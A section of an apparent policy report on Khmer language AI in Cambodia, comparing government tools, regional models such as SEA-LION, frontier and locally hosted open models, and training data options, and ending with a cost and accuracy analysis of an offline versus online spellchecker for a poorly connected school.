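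Cambodian public bodies already run several tools of this kind. TranslateKH, from the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, is a free translator between Khmer and English. It works online and offline, requires no account and keeps its data on servers in Cambodia, according to Cambodia Investment Review's *Cambodia Launches TranslateKH to Support Business Efficiency and Strengthen Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The ministry considers it about as accurate as Google Translate, but there appears to be no published test of this. Another tool reads Khmer and English text on identity documents. The OECD's entry on it, *Khmer eKYC OCR API* (2026), reports that CamDigiKey, the government's sign-on app, runs on it and that more than 45 public bodies and companies can use it for free.

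Individuals and start-ups are also building Khmer tools, such as the transcription service that Kiripost profiled. Seng Sovannpanha, a Cambodian developer, trained a language model called *Bayon* from scratch on 1.36 billion tokens, mostly from the Khmer part of FineWeb2. It has about 100 million parameters and can continue a Khmer text, but it has no published test scores. Even this small model is slightly too large for its training text, which would suit a model of 68 million parameters by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

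### Regional models

Developers of regional models start with a finished open model and resume its training on a new mixture of text, a step called continued pre-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, and training tries to reduce

L = w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂ + …,

where L₁ is the average prediction error on text from source 1 and w₁ is that source's share of the mixture. If Khmer has a share of 0.01, even a large improvement in Khmer barely changes the total, so other languages drive most of the adjustment. Developers also include English and code, because a model trained only on new material loses some of its earlier skills.

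In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose their mix of training data after trial runs of 10 billion tokens each. The final 200 billion tokens were 55% text in regional languages, 25% English and 20% code. The team then trained the models on instructions paired with answers, and merged the models' parameters with those of other models to recover lost abilities.

The table compares four SEA-LION models with the chat versions of the models they came from, using average scores on SEA-HELM. The test changed between versions 3 and 4.8, so scores are comparable only within a row.

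| Regional model | Original model | Before | After | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 41.5 | 61.8 | 4 |
| SEA-LION v3, 9B | Gemma 2 | 55.3 | 69.4 | 4 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | 46.9 | 51.6 | 7 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 49.3 | 63.4 | 7 |

Every regional model scored higher on average than the model it was built from, although the 30B model's Thai score fell from 62.9 to 62.6. The two version 3 models also improved on English tests. None of these averages includes Khmer, because Ng and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for it.

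Khmer may not gain as much as the tested languages. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that one branch of SEA-LION v4, built on Google's Gemma, was trained on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, including Khmer. All the Khmer in FineWeb2 would come to roughly 1.5 billion tokens with Gemma 3's tokenizer, equal to 0.3% of that total. The developers may have repeated the text or found more, but Khmer's share was probably small. Another branch, built on Alibaba's Qwen, had no Khmer in its continued pre-training.

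The newest release, *SEA-LION-v4.8*, emphasizes Khmer even less. Its continued pre-training included Khmer only as sentences paired with English translations, with a sampling weight of 2. Burmese had the same weight for translations and another 10 for instruction data. The instruction training that followed covered Burmese and six other regional languages, but not Khmer. The developers warn that more text may bring diminishing returns for languages its tokenizer represents poorly, such as Khmer. It is therefore unknown whether this model handles Khmer better than the original Nemotron.

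Good Khmer text is harder to obtain than computing power. Training the 120B version took about 8,700 chip-hours, based on the processor count and running times in the report. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $26,000, excluding staff, data, failed experiments and the cost of creating Nemotron itself. When AI Singapore signed an agreement with AI Forum Cambodia in January 2025, its head of applied research, William Tjhi, said that the underlying Khmer ability was not strong enough for advanced instruction tasks. The Better Cambodia reported that the two organisations would first gather text by converting PDF files and transcribing speech. The partners do not appear to have released a Khmer model since.

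Cambodia's promised large language model has also yet to be delivered. The Ministry of Post and Telecommunications' *Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists data collection for the model among current projects. *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (Chea, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the ministry expected to launch it as open source "in the near future". In June the minister included the creation of a language model among the ministry's achievements, but the announcement mentions no release, size or test result (Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, 2026). The strategy was still a draft that month, according to the OECD's entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026).

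Talks with large companies are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK discussed digital cooperation with Cambodia's investment council. AKP's *CDC, Chinese AI Firm iFLYTEK Discuss Digital Transformation Cooperation* (2026) mentions no Khmer product or budget.

### Frontier models and open models run locally

Users of frontier models do not need to supply Khmer training data, and these models write the best Khmer answers of those tested. However, their owners can change the price, withdraw a version or alter its behaviour, and a Cambodian school or ministry has little say. A ministry may also be unwilling or unable to send confidential documents to servers abroad.

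An institution can keep control of its documents by running an open model on its own servers. *Khmer Intelligent Document AI Agent (KIDAI-A)* (2026) describes a Cambodian system that does this with versions of Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Its developers added their own Khmer speech recogniser, trained on more than 500 hours of audio, and programs that read scanned pages. A prototype answers questions about some 400 government documents. The system is still under development, and its developers project that it will cut the time staff spend processing documents by 60% to 80%. Choosing an open model does mean giving up some quality, since the leading closed models scored higher than every open one on *Khmer PFGen-Bench*.

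### New data

New data can improve every kind of tool, provided other developers may use it. KIDAI-A's speech collection is nearly five times as large as Digital Divide Data's 106.5 hours, but it is proprietary, so another team would have to record or buy its own. Similarly, the data file of the 2022 official dictionary may be used only for research. Permission to use it in any product would cost far less than compiling another dictionary.

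Native speakers can write about subjects that English sources rarely cover. Chuor (2026), a researcher at the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology, argues in *Local languages and cultural data are essential for inclusive AI* that Cambodia cannot do without such data, people who can select and label it, or the computing power to train models on it.

Having a model write the data is cheaper. Two other language models wrote about 5 million of the instruction pairs for SEA-LION v3, working in regional languages. The risk of flawed data is greater in Khmer, because models make more mistakes in it. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* reports an error rate for Gemma 4 31B's filtered answers that would leave about 4,800 flawed ones in a set of 10,000. Only a person who knows Khmer could reliably remove them.

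Generated text can also be repetitive. The benchmark's developers compared equal numbers of Khmer answers from two versions of Gemma 4 31B. In the base version's answers, 54% of the three-cluster strings were distinct, compared with only 20% in the chat version's. The chat version made fewer mistakes but repeated itself more. Using several models increases variety. Forty answers from one family of models contained 59% of the three-cluster strings in a separate set of answers, while forty from eight families contained 74%. But mixing models does not remove errors, especially those that several models share.

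Data translated from English tends to keep the topics and phrasing of the original. A team could translate instructions for general tasks, such as shortening a letter, and pay Khmer speakers to write the material on Cambodian law, school subjects and daily life. Philippy and colleagues divided the work in a similar way for Luxembourgish.

### Whether local tools are still worth building

Critics of local tools can point out that general models have improved quickly and that the best ones now perform far better in Khmer than the small regional models. A Cambodian team could spend two years on a summarizer and find before release that a general model already does the job better. Each tool also needs its own data and a maintainer, which is hard to sustain when even a spellchecker project runs out of money. The ministry's draft strategy concludes that using existing models with slight adaptation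 is currently the most feasible option.

Defenders of local tools reply that general progress does not reach every language at the same time. For example, Nemotron 3 Super is large and recent but scored barely above chance in Burmese. Cambodians can correct a local tool themselves, make it follow the official spelling and keep it running if a foreign company changes its terms. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* cites the risk of changing terms in support of ILMU, which the Malaysian conglomerate YTL is building from scratch with Universiti Malaya. Chuor adds that leading models remain weak in Khmer, though the 2026 test results support this only for some models and tasks.

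The critics have the better argument about large general models for Khmer. There is too little Khmer text to train a competitive one from scratch, and an open model that a team can adapt already has most of the abilities needed. Their argument is much weaker against small tools that work offline, handle confidential documents or enforce a national standard, because a better model abroad does not meet those needs. It is weakest against data and tests, because developers can use the same well-labelled collection of Khmer misspellings to train a small checker this year and evaluate a frontier model next year.

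If a general model small enough for a cheap phone became good at Khmer, one download could replace several separate tools. None of the small models tested so far comes close. Until a newer one does, it makes sense to keep local tools simple and inexpensive to replace, and to publish the data used to build them.

### Choosing a spellchecker for a school with a poor connection

Consider a school where pupils write on phones with 3 GB of memory and are online about 10% of the time. The memory a model needs is roughly

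memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

A regional model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, needs 4 GB, more than the whole phone has. A purpose-built checker is much smaller. Its word list would take 1 or 2 MB, and the models that divide sentences and rank corrections would need about 100 MB at 8 bits per parameter if they had 100 million parameters in total.

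A frontier model would run on the company's servers, so the phone's memory would not matter, and the price would not be prohibitive. Suppose 300 pupils each check one Khmer text a day. A text that would take 200 tokens in English takes about 650 in Khmer with OpenAI's o200k tokenizer. At $2.50 per million tokens read and an assumed $10 per million written, 200 school days would cost about $490, or $1.60 per pupil. A program that sent the text again after every sentence would cost several times more.

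The connection is the real constraint. Let a be the share of the time that pupils are online, f the share of mistakes that the frontier model corrects, and l the share that the offline checker corrects. Then

online only = a × f

offline only = l

both = a × f + (1 − a) × l.

The 2025 Khmer spellchecker's first suggestion was right for 80% of known misspellings, so we use 0.80 for l. No one has measured f for Khmer, so we assume 0.95, about the level of the English models.

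| Time online | Online only | Offline only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 82% |
| 50% | 48% | 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 86% | 80% | 94% |

On these assumptions, the online checker alone is better only if pupils are connected more than 84% of the time, and even a perfect one would need more than 80%. The offline checker might correct fewer mistakes in real essays than in its published test, but it would have to do extremely badly to be the worse choice for this school.

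The school should therefore choose the offline checker. Its developers should normalize the text first, show three suggestions instead of changing words automatically, and let teachers add names from the class register. The developers would need permission to use the official dictionary, but could start with SBBIC's free list. Before giving the checker to pupils, they should measure how often it flags correct words, because children are less able than adults to recognise when it is wrong.

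Teachers could use a frontier model when they are online, mainly for confused homophones and awkward sentences, which the offline checker cannot handle. An office in Phnom Penh with a reliable connection might reasonably use the frontier model for everything except confidential letters.
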